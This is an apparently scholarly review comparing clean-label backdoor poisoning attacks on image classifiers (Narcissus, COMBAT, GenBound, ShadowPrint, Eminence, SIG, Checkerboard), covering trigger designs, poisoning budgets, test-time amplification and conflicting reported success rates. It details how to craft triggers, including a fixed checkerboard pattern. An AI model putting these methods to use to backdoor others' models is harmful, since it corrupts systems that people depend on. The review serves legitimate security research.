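Huynh and colleagues tested COMBAT on CIFAR-10, on ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes, and on CelebA faces sorted into eight classes by makeup, smile and open mouth. With a budget of 10/255 and a global poison rate of 5%, the success rates were 97.73% on CIFAR-10, 83.78% on the ImageNet classes and 99.84% on CelebA.

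On CIFAR-10, that rate means 2,500 poisoned images, which is half of the target class and a hundred times as many as in the main Narcissus experiment. Clean accuracy fell by only 0.19 percentage points, but the results table doesn't include accuracy on the target class.

A second experiment used 25 poisoned images and a budget of 16/255, and a third lowered the budget to 4/255. The table lists success rates on CIFAR-10, where all poisoned images had correct labels.

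| Attack | Global poison rate 5% | 25 images | Budget of 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 5.49% | 0.79% | 0.81% |
| Label-consistent poisoning | 65.69% | 0.79% | 0.47% |
| Sleeper Agent | 60.90% | 9.06% | 10.57% |
| Narcissus, without amplification | 89.09% | 47.86% | 70.12% |
| COMBAT | 97.73% | 72.31% | 83.20% |

With 25 images, Narcissus scores 47.86% in this table and 97.36% in the experiments of Zeng and colleagues. Huynh and colleagues left out its threefold test-time amplification to make the comparison fair. That is a reasonable way to compare triggers at equal strength, and COMBAT's is clearly better. But amplification is part of Narcissus, and the table has no amplified version of COMBAT, so which attack is more dangerous remains an open question.

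The surrogate in these tests had the same architecture as the victim model. COMBAT also worked against other architectures at the 5% rate, with success rates between 87.10% and 98.70% on CIFAR-10. The exception was a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) trained on the ImageNet subset, where the attack succeeded 23.11% of the time. Huynh and colleagues attribute this to the small dataset of 13,000 images. Yet that transformer classified 81.20% of clean images correctly, while the CIFAR-10 transformer classified only 76.92% correctly and the attack succeeded against it 87.10% of the time. A poorly trained victim model therefore can't be the whole explanation.

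The most direct test of the alternating method is an ablation in which Huynh and colleagues trained a generator against a fixed surrogate that had learned only from clean data. They compared this generator with full COMBAT on CIFAR-10 at several noise strengths, and report that alternation gave higher success rates when the trigger was small. They present the results in a graph rather than as numbers.

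How much this comparison proves depends on whether the avoidance loss stayed in place. If it did, the generator without alternation had to make one clean classifier call a truck a bird while another clean classifier still called it a truck. That is almost impossible because, as Huynh and colleagues point out, noise that fools one clean network tends to fool others. The gap would then exaggerate the weakness of a clean surrogate. Narcissus scored 89.09% at the same poison rate and budget, which suggests that a clean surrogate can guide an attack fairly well, although Narcissus differs from COMBAT in other ways.

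### A trigger derived from an error bound

In *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) developed their attack, which Yang and colleagues call GenBound, from theory. A clean-label training set contains triggered birds labeled "bird" but no triggered trucks, so a network can fit it perfectly and still classify a triggered truck as a truck. Yu and colleagues asked what properties a trigger needs so that fitting the poisoned data well guarantees a working backdoor.

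Their theorem compares a network $\mathcal{G}$ trained on clean data with a network $\mathcal{F}$ trained on poisoned data, and sets three conditions:

- $\mathcal{G}$ gives triggered birds a low probability of being birds.
- The triggers for different classes resemble one another.
- The difference between the two networks' outputs for the target class is about the same for the trigger alone as for the trigger on an image.

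The reasoning runs as follows. $\mathcal{F}$ labels triggered birds "bird" and $\mathcal{G}$ does not, so $\mathcal{F}$ must have learned something from the poison. The third condition ties what it learned to the trigger rather than to the bird underneath. Since trucks carry similar triggers, $\mathcal{F}$ should label triggered trucks "bird" as well. When the conditions nearly hold and there is enough data, the backdoor's failure rate is at most on the order of

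$$\frac{1}{\alpha} \times \text{(average loss on the poisoned training set)},$$

where $\alpha$ is the target-class poison rate. The factor $1/\alpha$ is 10 when the attacker poisons a tenth of the class and 200 for 25 images out of 5,000. The guarantee therefore weakens just where the attacks with very few images operate.

The first condition is the opposite of the Narcissus objective, because the trigger must make birds look less like birds to a clean network. In this respect GenBound is closer to the label-consistent poisoning of Turner and colleagues.

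To meet the conditions, Yu and colleagues build the trigger from two parts. Most of the image gets adversarial noise, computed separately for each image to make a network trained on clean data misclassify it. The upper left corner gets a "shortcut", a pattern so simple that even a tiny network can use it to tell triggered images from clean ones. They optimize this pattern and a two-layer network together to reduce the same loss. Like COMBAT's surrogate, this small network trains on the trigger while the trigger is still changing. But it learns only whether an image carries the trigger, so it doesn't imitate the victim's task.

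All the attacks were clean-label. With 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and a perturbation limit of 16/255 in training and at test time, the success rate was 90% to 93% on three architectures. With 300 images, it was 86% on ResNet-18. These rates include test images that already belong to the target class, so a useless trigger would score about 10%.

The global poison rates for the other datasets understate how much of the target class was poisoned. Yu and colleagues poisoned 0.8% of the training set for CIFAR-100 and for a 100-class version of Tiny-ImageNet, and the attack succeeded 92% and 82% of the time, respectively. Each class makes up 1% of those training sets, so the attacker altered 80% of the target class. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy fell from 76% to 72%.

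A comparison of trigger types on CIFAR-10, with 500 images, supports the theory at the usual budget but also shows its limits. The universal adversarial perturbation in the table is one fixed pattern that makes a clean-trained model misclassify many inputs.

| Trigger | Success at 16/255 | Success at 32/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise, the same for all images | 12% | 99% |
| Universal adversarial perturbation | 51% | 92% |
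| Adversarial noise for each image | 22% | 80% |
| Shortcut alone | 30% | 93% |
| GenBound (adversarial noise and shortcut) | 93% | 99% |

At 16/255, neither part works well alone but the combination works very well, so the objective matters a great deal when the trigger must be faint. It hardly matters when the attacker can use a 32/255 trigger and poison 500 images, because random noise then does just as well as GenBound.

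The comparison with Narcissus also supports training the trigger against a poisoned surrogate. When Yu and colleagues held both attacks to 16/255 throughout, Narcissus reached 50% and GenBound 93%. When they ran Narcissus under its own settings, including amplification, it reached 92%.

### Triggers that erase the difference between images

Two further attacks keep the surrogate frozen and leave the target class out of the trigger's objective. *Poison in the Well* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced ShadowPrint, and *The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2025) introduced Eminence. The papers share five authors, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

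Both attacks blend one pattern $q$ into every image, giving $(1-w)x + wq$ with a blending weight $w$. Let $z_i$ be the surrogate's features for the $i$-th triggered image. For ShadowPrint, the attacker looks for the pattern that makes these features point in the same direction:

$$\max_q\; \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i \ne j} \frac{z_i \cdot z_j}{\|z_i\|\,\|z_j\|}.$$

(The paper prints this quantity as a loss to minimize, which would push the features apart, but the surrounding text makes the intention clear.) The Eminence attacker instead minimizes the average distance $\|z_i - z_j\|$ between pairs of triggered images.

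This objective addresses the weakness of clean-label poisoning. If a triggered bird and a triggered truck have almost the same features, the network's final layer can't treat them differently, so learning to label triggered birds as birds also means learning to label triggered trucks as birds. The bird's own features no longer explain the label because the trigger overwhelms them. If the features were identical, correctly labeled poison would have the same effect on the final layer as mislabeled poison.

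In the Eminence paper, Feng and colleagues also argue that the triggered images cluster in the sparsely populated region between classes, where a few examples can shift the decision boundary. The loss doesn't ensure this, because it is zero whenever all the features coincide, even in the middle of the "bird" region. The proof simply assumes that the cluster lies about equally far from the classes.

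Their main proposition is that the attack's failure probability falls exponentially with the number of poisoned images, $k$. They state it for relabeled images, a dirty-label setting, and then extend the claim to clean labels. The proposition assumes that the poisoned images act independently and that each pushes the model toward the target class on average. Even under these assumptions, the guarantee is weak for very small $k$. The bound on the failure probability is $e^{-ck}$ with $c = \mu^2/8B^2$, where $\mu$ is the average push and $B$ the largest possible one. Since $\mu$ can't exceed $B$, $c$ is at most $1/8$. For five images the bound is therefore at least $e^{-5/8} \approx 0.54$, so the highest success rate the proposition can guarantee is 46%.

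ShadowPrint's clean-label results cover global poison rates of 0.01% and 0.05%, or 5 and 25 CIFAR-10 images. With a ResNet-34 surrogate, five poisoned images produced success rates of 96.2% to 100% on three victim architectures, and 25 produced 100% on all three. The paper's other main table reports dirty-label attacks, and its "data-free" experiment is also based on them, so neither supports a claim about clean-label attacks.

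Eminence reports clean-label results separately, all at a poisoning rate of 0.01%. The attack success rates range from 94.3% to 100% on convolutional networks such as ResNet and from 87.4% to 100% on transformers.

These results call for caution. On Tiny-ImageNet, convolutional models poisoned with the clean-label version of Eminence lost 2.7 to 5.7 percentage points of clean accuracy, although only 0.01% of the training set, ten of 100,000 images, was poisoned. ShadowPrint shows similar losses. Ten images are unlikely to do that much damage, so the clean and poisoned models may have differed in some other way, such as their training settings.

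The triggers may also be much stronger than those in the other attacks. Feng and colleagues varied ShadowPrint's blending weight on CIFAR-10 but didn't specify the label setting. The success rate was between 20% and 57% at a weight of 0.1 and above 99% at 0.2. A weight of 0.2 can change a pixel by 51/255, about three times the usual budget, even if the pattern stays within the normal range of pixel values. Eminence showed the same steep rise between weights of 0.05 and 0.2. Its stated limit applies to the pattern rather than to the change in the image, and the paper gives no value for it. The five-image results therefore can't be compared with COMBAT's 72.31% or GenBound's 93% as if only the number of images differed. Neither ShadowPrint nor Eminence reports how often the trigger works on a model trained without poison, which matters especially when a pattern is strong enough to overpower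 the image.

### What the attacker pays in computation

A Narcissus attacker trains one surrogate and then runs a short search for a single pattern. COMBAT requires a clean classifier, a surrogate and a generator, and each generator update has to run through both classifiers. A COMBAT attacker must also repeat the joint training for each new target class, unless they use the multi-target variant. In exchange, they get a trigger that works at lower strength and has little effect on clean models.

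Yu and colleagues timed GenBound on a single graphics card. For CIFAR-10, the network that supplies the adversarial noise took 400 minutes to train and the shortcut network took 30, compared with 120 for the victim model. Most of the time went into adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it. For Tiny-ImageNet, the attacker's two networks took 1,648 minutes and the victim model took 250. Computing triggers took another two minutes per 100 CIFAR-10 images. The attacker also has to compute triggers for test inputs, which takes more than a second each, whereas a COMBAT attacker needs only one pass through the generator.

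ShadowPrint and Eminence should need the least computation of the four methods, although neither paper gives run times. The search changes only the pattern, and the attacker can add the finished pattern to any input immediately. For Eminence, Feng and colleagues use a pretrained public network as the surrogate, so the attacker doesn't have to train one.

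## The case for a fixed pattern that needs no surrogate

Yang and colleagues argue that the attacker can skip all of this computation. Their trigger, Checkerboard, makes alternating pixels slightly lighter and slightly darker, like the squares of a chessboard. The attacker can write down the pattern without training a network or looking at any images, and preparing the poisoned images for CIFAR-10 takes less than 0.1 seconds. In their view, a trigger only has to stand out from the variation in ordinary photographs and need not resemble the target class. They posted the paper in May 2026, and their later revision differs in some of its experiments.

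### An older fixed signal

The idea of a fixed, easily detected signal goes back to an early clean-label backdoor that later papers call SIG. In *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) looked for a signal that a network would easily pick out from the rest of the image but a person would hardly see.

The right signal depended on the images. Handwritten digits sit on a nearly uniform dark background, so Barni and colleagues used a ramp, a brightness that rises steadily from the left edge to the right. In their tests, a ramp got lost in the busier photographs of traffic signs. There they used a wave instead:

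$$v(i,j) = \Delta \sin(2\pi j f/m),$$

where $i$ and $j$ are the pixel's row and column, $m$ is the number of columns, $\Delta$ is the strength and $f$ is the number of waves across the image. They set $f = 6$ and $\Delta = 20$ on the 0–255 scale.

SIG had to poison a large share of the target class. When Barni and colleagues altered 20% of the target digit's images, the success rate ranged from 23% to 77% depending on the digit. At 40% it ranged from 69% to 91%, and below 20% it fell quickly. For traffic signs they altered 20% of the class, about 200 images, and reported success rates of 26% to 73% with the weakest test-time signal and 78% to 93% with the strongest. Those rates are averages over only the seven of fifteen classes on which the attack worked best, so they overstate its success across all fifteen.

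Barni and colleagues left the search for the best signal to future work. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues measured a 92.5% success rate for SIG under its published settings with 500 poisoned images, but only 0.36% with 20 images and a budget of 10/255. They set out to derive a fixed pattern that would work with 20 images.

### From standing out to a checkerboard

Four neighboring pixels in a smooth part of a photograph might have values 100 and 102 in the top row and 101 and 103 in the bottom row. Adding 10 to all four gives an ordinary, slightly brighter photograph. Adding 10 to the top left and bottom right and subtracting 10 from the other two gives 110 and 92 above 91 and 113. Each pixel still changes by 10, but smooth parts of photographs don't contain such jumps between neighbors.

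Yang and colleagues make this precise with the Fisher ratio, a standard measure of how well two groups can be told apart. Let $x$ be a clean image and $p = x + \alpha\delta$ the same image with the trigger, where $\delta$ is a pattern with values between $-1$ and $1$ and $\alpha$ is its strength. A list of weights $w$ reduces each image to a single number, $w \cdot x$ or $w \cdot p$. The ratio is

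$$J(w) = \frac{\left(\mathbb{E}[w \cdot p] - \mathbb{E}[w \cdot x]\right)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(w \cdot p) + \mathrm{Var}(w \cdot x)}.$$

It is large when the trigger shifts this number a lot compared with how much the number varies between photographs.

Adding the same pattern to every image shifts the average by $\alpha\, w \cdot \delta$ and leaves the variance unchanged. That variance is $w^\top \Sigma w$, where the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each pixel varies and how closely each pair of pixels varies together. Choosing the weights that separate the two groups best, which are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, gives

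$$\max_w J(w) = \max_w \frac{\alpha^2 (w \cdot \delta)^2}{2\, w^\top \Sigma w} = \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta.$$

For a fixed strength, the most distinctive trigger is therefore the one with the largest $\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta$.

Suppose two neighboring pixels each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Brightening both by 1 gives $\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta = 2/1.9 \approx 1.05$. Brightening one and darkening the other by the same amount gives $2/0.1 = 20$. The two changes are equally large, but the second is 19 times as distinctive by this measure, because neighboring pixels usually get brighter or darker together.

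The attacker doesn't know $\Sigma$, so Yang and colleagues replace it with general assumptions about photographs. They also require the pattern to be the same in the red, green and blue channels, so that it changes brightness and not color. Without this luminance restriction, the formula might favor faint color changes, which they doubt every kind of network would detect.

The assumption about photographs is that a pixel tends to resemble its neighbors above, below, left and right. For a brightness pattern $g$, the quantity to maximize then becomes

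$$\lambda \sum_{\text{neighbors } i,j} a_{ij}\,(g_i - g_j)^2 + \beta \sum_i g_i^2,$$

where $\lambda$, $\beta$ and the weights $a_{ij}$ are positive. The first sum is the neighbor-difference energy. The second is the same for every pattern that uses its full strength at every pixel, so it doesn't help choose between them.

Since each value lies between $-1$ and $1$, the squared difference between two neighbors is at most 4, and it reaches 4 only when one is $1$ and the other is $-1$. Only the checkerboard and its negative, with light and dark swapped, reach 4 for every pair of neighbors, so the answer is the same whatever positive numbers the attacker puts in the formula.

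On a grid of two by two pixels there are four neighboring pairs. With all weights equal to 1, the energies are:

- **Checkerboard:** all four pairs differ by 2, giving $4 \times 2^2 = 16$.
- **Stripes:** only two pairs differ, giving 8.
- **Constant brightness:** no pairs differ, giving 0.

Pixel values can't go below 0 or above 255, which cuts off part of the trigger in very dark or very bright areas. The exact optimal trigger then depends on the images. Yang and colleagues show that the checkerboard is still optimal if this clipping affects all pixels equally on average.

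### Results with 20 images and with one

On CIFAR-10, 20 poisoned images with a budget of 10/255 gave a success rate of 95.72% without test-time amplification. The victim was a ResNet-18, and its clean accuracy did not fall. Yang and colleagues then repeated the attack with different target classes:

| Dataset | Poisoned images | Share of target class | Budget | Target classes tested | Success rates |
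|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.4% | 10/255 | 10 | 90.35–96.78% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 10% | 10/255 | 10 | 95.65–99.98% |
| CelebA, eight classes | 20 | about 0.1% on average | 10/255 | 8 | 100% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 520 | about 40% | 16/255 | 10 | 79.25–87.63% |

The CIFAR-10 row is the best evidence that a trigger need not resemble its target. The same pattern sent images to any of the ten classes, depending only on which class's training images carried it, and one pattern can't resemble each class more than it resembles the other nine. Resemblance may still help, as Zeng and colleagues claim for Narcissus, but an attack can apparently work without it.

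ImageNet photographs are larger and full of texture, and the attacker had to alter about two-fifths of the class. In the first version of the paper, Yang and colleagues used 600 images and the weaker budget of 10/255. With randomly chosen images, the attack succeeded 0.08% of the time. When they poisoned the smoothest images in the class, the rate rose to 57.33%. The same selection made no difference on CIFAR-10. The increase on ImageNet supports their claim that a trigger has to stand out from its background, since the pattern and the number of images stayed the same. But very smooth photographs may also be unusual examples of their class, and *Wicked Oddities* gives a separate reason to expect unusual images to carry a trigger well.

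The attack was weaker on transformers trained from scratch. On four convolutional networks, poisoning 20 CIFAR-10 images gave success rates of 89.09% to 98.83%. On two transformers, Yang and colleagues poisoned 100 images but got only 76.06% and 53.58%. Doubling the trigger at test time raised these rates to 99.89% and 94.58%. The transformers were also worse at the ordinary task, and Yang and colleagues suggest that stronger models learn the backdoor more readily.

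Their most surprising result is a 74.41% success rate from poisoning a single image out of 50,000. Training made 100 passes over the data, so the network was trained on the trigger only 100 times. In the first version of the paper, doubling the trigger at test time gave a success rate of 99.15%.

This result is hard to reconcile with part of their reasoning. They argue that a network can pick out the trigger because it is the only thing that stays constant across the poisoned images. With one poisoned image, the trigger is no more constant than the rest of the picture. If the result holds, the network must rely on the checkerboard over the picture's other features for some other reason, presumably because almost no clean image contains anything like it.

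### Distinctive patterns that networks don't learn

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the derivation does not prove that a network will learn the checkerboard. They separate the trigger's construction from its acquisition, meaning whether training links the pattern to the target class, and leave acquisition to experiment. The Fisher ratio compares clean images with the same images after the trigger has been added to all of them. It does not include labels, the target class or the number of poisoned images.

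The linear classifier used earlier to examine Narcissus may show how the two are connected. Each training image changes that classifier's response to the trigger in proportion to $x \cdot \delta$. For the four smooth pixels above, the checkerboard gives $100 - 102 - 101 + 103 = 0$. Clean images like this one don't change the response, so the few poisoned images can shape it with almost no interference. A uniform brightening gives 406, so every clean image would raise or lower the response. But a deep network could behave quite differently.

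Yang and colleagues tested this by comparing several patterns on CIFAR-10, all with 20 images and a budget of 10/255. The table lists each pattern's success rate and its neighbor-difference energy on a 32-by-32-pixel grid, again with equal weights.

| Pattern | Neighbor-difference energy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | 7,936 | 95.72% |
| Vertical stripes, one pixel wide | 3,968 | 84.01% |
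| Horizontal stripes, one pixel wide | 3,968 | 58.44% |
| Checkerboard of 2×2 blocks | 3,840 | 33.93% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise (each pixel randomly light or dark) | 3,968 on average | 4.15% |
| Random noise | about 1,300 per color channel on average | 0.64% |

The pattern with the highest energy has the highest success rate, and the one with the lowest energy has the lowest. Between these extremes, energy predicts success poorly. Four patterns have almost the same energy, yet their success rates range from 4.15% to 84.01%. Rotating the stripes by 90 degrees does not change the computed energy, but it lowers the success rate by 26 percentage points.

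Stripes differ from salt-and-pepper noise in their regularity, which could plausibly matter for two reasons. First, convolutional networks slide small filters across the image, so one filter can detect a repeating pattern everywhere. Second, the victim's training includes random spatial changes, usually small shifts and mirror flips. A checkerboard shifted by one pixel is still a checkerboard with light and dark swapped, but shifted salt-and-pepper noise no longer lines up with the original. Yang and colleagues didn't test either explanation, and neither accounts for the gap between the two kinds of stripes.

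Two other patterns in the same study give further reason to doubt the Fisher ratio itself. For these, Yang and colleagues dropped the assumption about neighboring pixels and estimated $\Sigma$ from all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They searched for the pattern with the largest $\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta$, starting from the direction in which the images vary least and flipping one value at a time until no flip increased this value. The resulting trigger succeeded 93.48% of the time when the search was limited to brightness, but 10.23% of the time when the color channels could differ.

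The unrestricted search includes every brightness pattern, so it should find a pattern at least as distinctive as the brightness pattern, although this isn't guaranteed because the search stops at a local optimum. The trigger that failed therefore probably had the higher Fisher ratio. Restricting the trigger to luminance made the difference, and that restriction doesn't follow from the Fisher ratio.

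In the first version of the paper, Yang and colleagues justified the restriction by noting that the first layers of convolutional networks tend to act as edge detectors that respond mainly to brightness. This is knowledge about networks rather than photographs, so the design still relies on what researchers have learned from training many vision models, even though the attacker doesn't need to train a surrogate. By contrast, replacing the measured covariance with the simple assumption about neighbors doesn't seem to have hurt performance, since the checkerboard did slightly better than the brightness pattern computed from real data.

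The checkerboard solution also depends on which pixels count as neighbors. Diagonal neighbors in a photograph resemble each other too, but in a checkerboard they have the same value and contribute nothing. If the formula gives each diagonal pair a weight of $\eta$, stripes on the two-by-two grid score $8 + 8\eta$ while the checkerboard stays at 16, so stripes score higher once $\eta$ exceeds 1. On larger grids the threshold drops toward one half. Yang and colleagues work this out themselves and treat the four-neighbor grid as a modeling assumption. Another reasonable grid could have produced one of the striped patterns, with a success rate 12 to 37 points lower.

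The same measure does fit SIG's poor performance with few images. The traffic-sign wave changes slowly from column to column and not at all from row to row, so its energy is about 600, a thirteenth of the checkerboard's. However, a strong enough blur removes the checkerboard's abrupt changes. Coarser 2×2 blocks survive blurring better but need more poisoned images.

All the Checkerboard results come from Yang and colleagues, and no independent replication appears to have been published. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) offers some theoretical support for the general idea. It analyzes an idealized victim and concludes that a backdoor works best, and harms clean accuracy least, when triggered images fall where clean images are rare. But its triggers differ from image to image, so it doesn't test whether one fixed pattern is enough.

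## How many poisoned images are needed

The attacks described so far poison anywhere from one image to several thousand, and the same number can look small as a global poison rate and large as a target-class poison rate. When all classes are the same size, the two figures are related by

$$\text{target-class poison rate} = \text{number of classes} \times \text{global poison rate}.$$

Zeng and colleagues poisoned 50 images in Tiny-ImageNet. These are 0.05% of the training set but 10% of the target class, because the dataset has 200 classes. For Checkerboard, Yang and colleagues poisoned 520 images in ImageNet-100, their 100-class subset of ImageNet. These are 0.4% of the training set, which is the rate given in their abstract, and 40% of the target class.

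| Attack and dataset | Poisoned images | Global poison rate | Target-class poison rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus, PubFig | 3 | 0.024% | about 2% |
| Narcissus, CIFAR-10 | 25 | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Narcissus, Tiny-ImageNet | 50 | 0.05% | 10% |
| Checkerboard, CelebA | 20 | 0.012% | 0.04% |
| Checkerboard, CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| Checkerboard, CIFAR-100 | 50 | 0.1% | 10% |
| Checkerboard, ImageNet-100 | 520 | 0.4% | 40% |
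| GenBound, CIFAR-100 | 400 | 0.8% | 80% |
| GenBound, CIFAR-10 | 500 | 1% | 10% |
| COMBAT, CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 5% | 50% |

The number of poisoned images is the best measure of the attacker's effort. It may also be a better predictor than either rate of whether the network learns the trigger. In the CelebA test, the target class had 46,088 images, about nine times as many as a CIFAR-10 class, yet 20 poisoned images were enough in both. If the trigger had to appear in a fixed share of the class, CelebA would have needed about 180. The comparison is imperfect because the face images are smoother than CIFAR-10 photographs, which Yang and colleagues suspect makes the trigger easier to learn.

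The global rate matters to a victim who checks random images from the whole training set. Suppose the victim can recognize a poisoned image on sight. At a global rate of 0.05%, 100 random images have about a 5% chance of including a poisoned one. But if the victim checks 20 random images from the target class, bullfrog, in the poisoned Tiny-ImageNet, the chance is 88%. Checking five random images from the target class in ImageNet-100 would give a 92% chance.

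The target-class rate is the relevant figure when the victim reviews the data class by class. It is also the share of the class that the attacker has to control. Someone who posts pictures online for a victim to scrape would struggle to supply 40% of a dataset's pictures of a common animal. But someone who contributes photographs of themselves to a face-recognition dataset may supply the entire class, so even a high target-class rate is feasible.

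Zeng and colleagues contrast their poison rates of at most 0.05% with the 5% to 20% that they say most earlier work used. But some clean-label studies, such as that of Barni and colleagues, report the poison rate as a share of the target class, and by that measure the Tiny-ImageNet attack also falls between 5% and 20%.

### Narcissus at 97% and at 0.5%

Published results for the same attack can differ widely even when the numbers of poisoned images are nearly equal. Zeng and colleagues reported a 97.36% success rate for Narcissus on CIFAR-10 with 25 poisoned images. Yang and colleagues reran the attack with 20 images and measured 0.53%, or 0.97% when they made the trigger 1.5 times as strong at test time.

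A rate of 0.53% suggests that the trigger had no effect. The poisoned model in the rerun classified 95.25% of clean images correctly. If its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, each class would receive about 0.53% of the other classes' images without any trigger.

Yang and colleagues also compared the attacks with 500 poisoned images, using what they call each method's published settings. Narcissus had a success rate of 50.1%, about half the original rate despite using twenty times as many images. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for Narcissus and four other attacks. The 20-image tests used a training budget of 10/255, while Checkerboard used 16/255 in the 500-image test.

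| Attack | 20 images, no amplification | 20 images, amplified 1.5 times | 500 images, published settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 0.53% | 0.97% | 50.1% |
| COMBAT | 6.08% | 23.17% | 92.18% |
| GenBound | 10.18% | 11.67% | 93.1% |
| SIG | 0.36% | 0.37% | 92.5% |
| Checkerboard | 95.72% | 99.76% | 100% |

In the 500-image column, GenBound's 93.1% agrees with the 93% that Yu and colleagues originally reported, and COMBAT's 92.18% is a little below the 97.73% that Huynh and colleagues measured with 2,500 images. Yang and colleagues therefore seem to have implemented both attacks correctly, but both still did badly with 20 images.

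For GenBound and SIG this is no contradiction, since nobody had claimed that they work with so few.

COMBAT is more informative because Huynh and colleagues had tested it with 25 images and no amplification. They measured 72.31% at a budget of 16/255, against 6.08% in the rerun, which used 20 images and a weaker trigger at 10/255. The rerun's conditions may therefore be too hard for triggers optimized on a surrogate, which would make the failure of Narcissus less surprising.

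The two Narcissus experiments differ in many more ways than the number of images:

| Setting | Zeng and colleagues | Yang and colleagues, 20-image rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned images | 25 | 20 |
| Training budget | 16/255 | 10/255 |
| Test-time amplification | 3 times | none or 1.5 times |
| Trigger strength at test time | 48/255 | 10/255 or 15/255 |
| Target class | bird (class 2) | airplane (class 0) |
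| Surrogate | ResNet-18 trained on Tiny-ImageNet, then on birds | ResNet-18, training data not specified |
| Victim's passes over the data | 200 | 100 |
| Success rate | 97.36% | 0.53% or 0.97% |

### A stronger trigger at test time

The largest difference in the table is in trigger strength at test time, which was at least three times as high in the original experiment. Without amplification, the success rate of Narcissus fell from 92% to 50% in tests by Yu and colleagues, and reached only 47.86% with 25 images in tests by Huynh and colleagues. Tripling the trigger strength therefore seems to account for 40 to 50 percentage points of the success rate.

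This also casts doubt on the 500-image comparison. The 50.1% for Narcissus and 93.1% for GenBound nearly match what Yu and colleagues found when they held both attacks to 16/255 in training and testing. Yang and colleagues don't state the amplification for each attack in that comparison. If they ran Narcissus without amplification, they left out a setting its inventors consider part of the attack, and 50.1% understates how well it can work with 500 images.

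Amplifying the trigger at test time helps Checkerboard too. With 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and a faint training trigger of 4/255, the attack succeeded 37.47% of the time when the test-time trigger was also 4/255. Raising the test-time trigger to 10/255 increased this to 95.92%, slightly more than when the training trigger was also 10/255. With a single poisoned image, a test-time trigger of 15/255 gave 95.87%, about the same as 20 images gave at 10/255.

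Even with 20 poisoned images, amplifying the trigger twofold raised the success rate from 50.23% to 89.26% against one of the two transformers and from 35.77% to 79.63% against the other. But amplification raised GenBound's success rate by only 1.5 percentage points in the 20-image rerun.

In *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained separate models at several trigger strengths for each of seven attacks, then tested every model at every strength. They generally found that a model trained on a weak trigger also responds to a stronger one, while a model trained on a strong trigger often fails to respond to a weaker one.

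Their results for SIG on CIFAR-10 illustrate this. Strengths are on the 0–255 scale, and a useless trigger scores about 10% in these tests.

| Training strength | Success at test strength 10 | Success at test strength 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66.28% | 96.51% |
| 20 | 19.77% | 96.52% |

An attacker who plans to use a trigger strength of 20 at test time can poison the training images at a strength of 10, making them less conspicuous without lowering the success rate. A training strength of 4 is too weak for the network to learn the trigger, and the success rate of models trained at that strength never rose above 13%, even at a test strength of 20.

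A simple calculation suggests why the effect runs in one direction. Suppose a network must add 4 points to the target class's score to fit the poisoned images. If the training trigger has strength 10, the network must learn a response of 0.4 points per unit, and a test trigger of strength 20 then adds 8 points. If the training trigger has strength 20, a response of 0.2 points per unit is enough, and a test trigger of strength 10 then adds only 2 points. A fainter training trigger therefore makes the network more sensitive to the trigger, if the network learns it at all.

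Lin and colleagues found exceptions when the trigger was strengthened by enlarging a patch. In one CelebA test, a model was trained with a patch 8 pixels wide. The attack worked 99.79% of the time with that patch, but only 34.11% of the time with a patch 24 pixels wide. They attribute such failures to the small overlap between patches of different sizes. Narcissus and Checkerboard triggers already cover the whole image, and amplification only increases their contrast, so this exception shouldn't affect them.

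Lin and colleagues say their findings challenge the common belief that the training and test triggers should match. Clean-label researchers had been departing from that practice since 2019, when Turner and colleagues amplified their triggers. The new study covers the full range of combinations of training and test triggers, but under conditions unlike those in dispute here. On CIFAR-10 it used a global poison rate of 5%, a hundred times the rate in the Narcissus experiment, and Narcissus was not among the seven attacks it tested. It supports the idea that amplification explains part of the gap, but it doesn't show how large that part is with 20 or 25 images.

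### The part that strength does not explain

Based on the test by Huynh and colleagues, the original Narcissus experiment would probably have had a success rate of about 48% without amplification. The rerun's rate was still far lower, at 0.53%. The training budget, which was 16/255 in the original and 10/255 in the rerun, may explain the remaining gap.

Zeng and colleagues' own tests of smaller budgets make this explanation hard to accept. In an ablation on CIFAR-10 with a global poison rate of 0.05%, the success rate fell as they reduced the budget, but it was still 30.6% (±8.12 percentage points) at 2/255. If they tripled the trigger at test time as usual, it reached only 6/255. That is weaker than the rerun's trigger in both training and testing, yet Narcissus succeeded about thirty times as often as in the amplified rerun.

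This conflicts with the COMBAT comparison, which suggested that 20 images at 10/255 might be too little. If the Narcissus ablation is right, 25 images at a fifth of that perturbation budget are enough for a partial backdoor. Both results could be true because the two attacks produce different triggers, but then COMBAT's failure does little to explain why Narcissus failed.

The ImageNet-100 rerun is also evidence that the perturbation budget is not the main cause. Yang and colleagues used the original budget of 16/255 and poisoned 40% of the target class, but Narcissus reached an attack success rate of only 10.25%, or 19.23% with 1.5-fold amplification. Zeng and colleagues had reported 85.81% on Tiny-ImageNet with 50 poisoned images. The comparison is loose because the datasets and amplification differ, but the attack did poorly in the rerun even with the usual training budget and ten times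 as many poisoned images.

The small difference between 20 and 25 poisoned images could matter if success depends on a sharp threshold. Checkerboard shows such a threshold on ImageNet-100, where using 13% more poisoned images (520 instead of 460) raised the success rate by 24.5 percentage points, from 59.23% to 83.76%. Going from 20 to 25 is a 25% increase, so the difference is worth testing, but only a far steeper threshold would explain a fall from about 48% to nothing.

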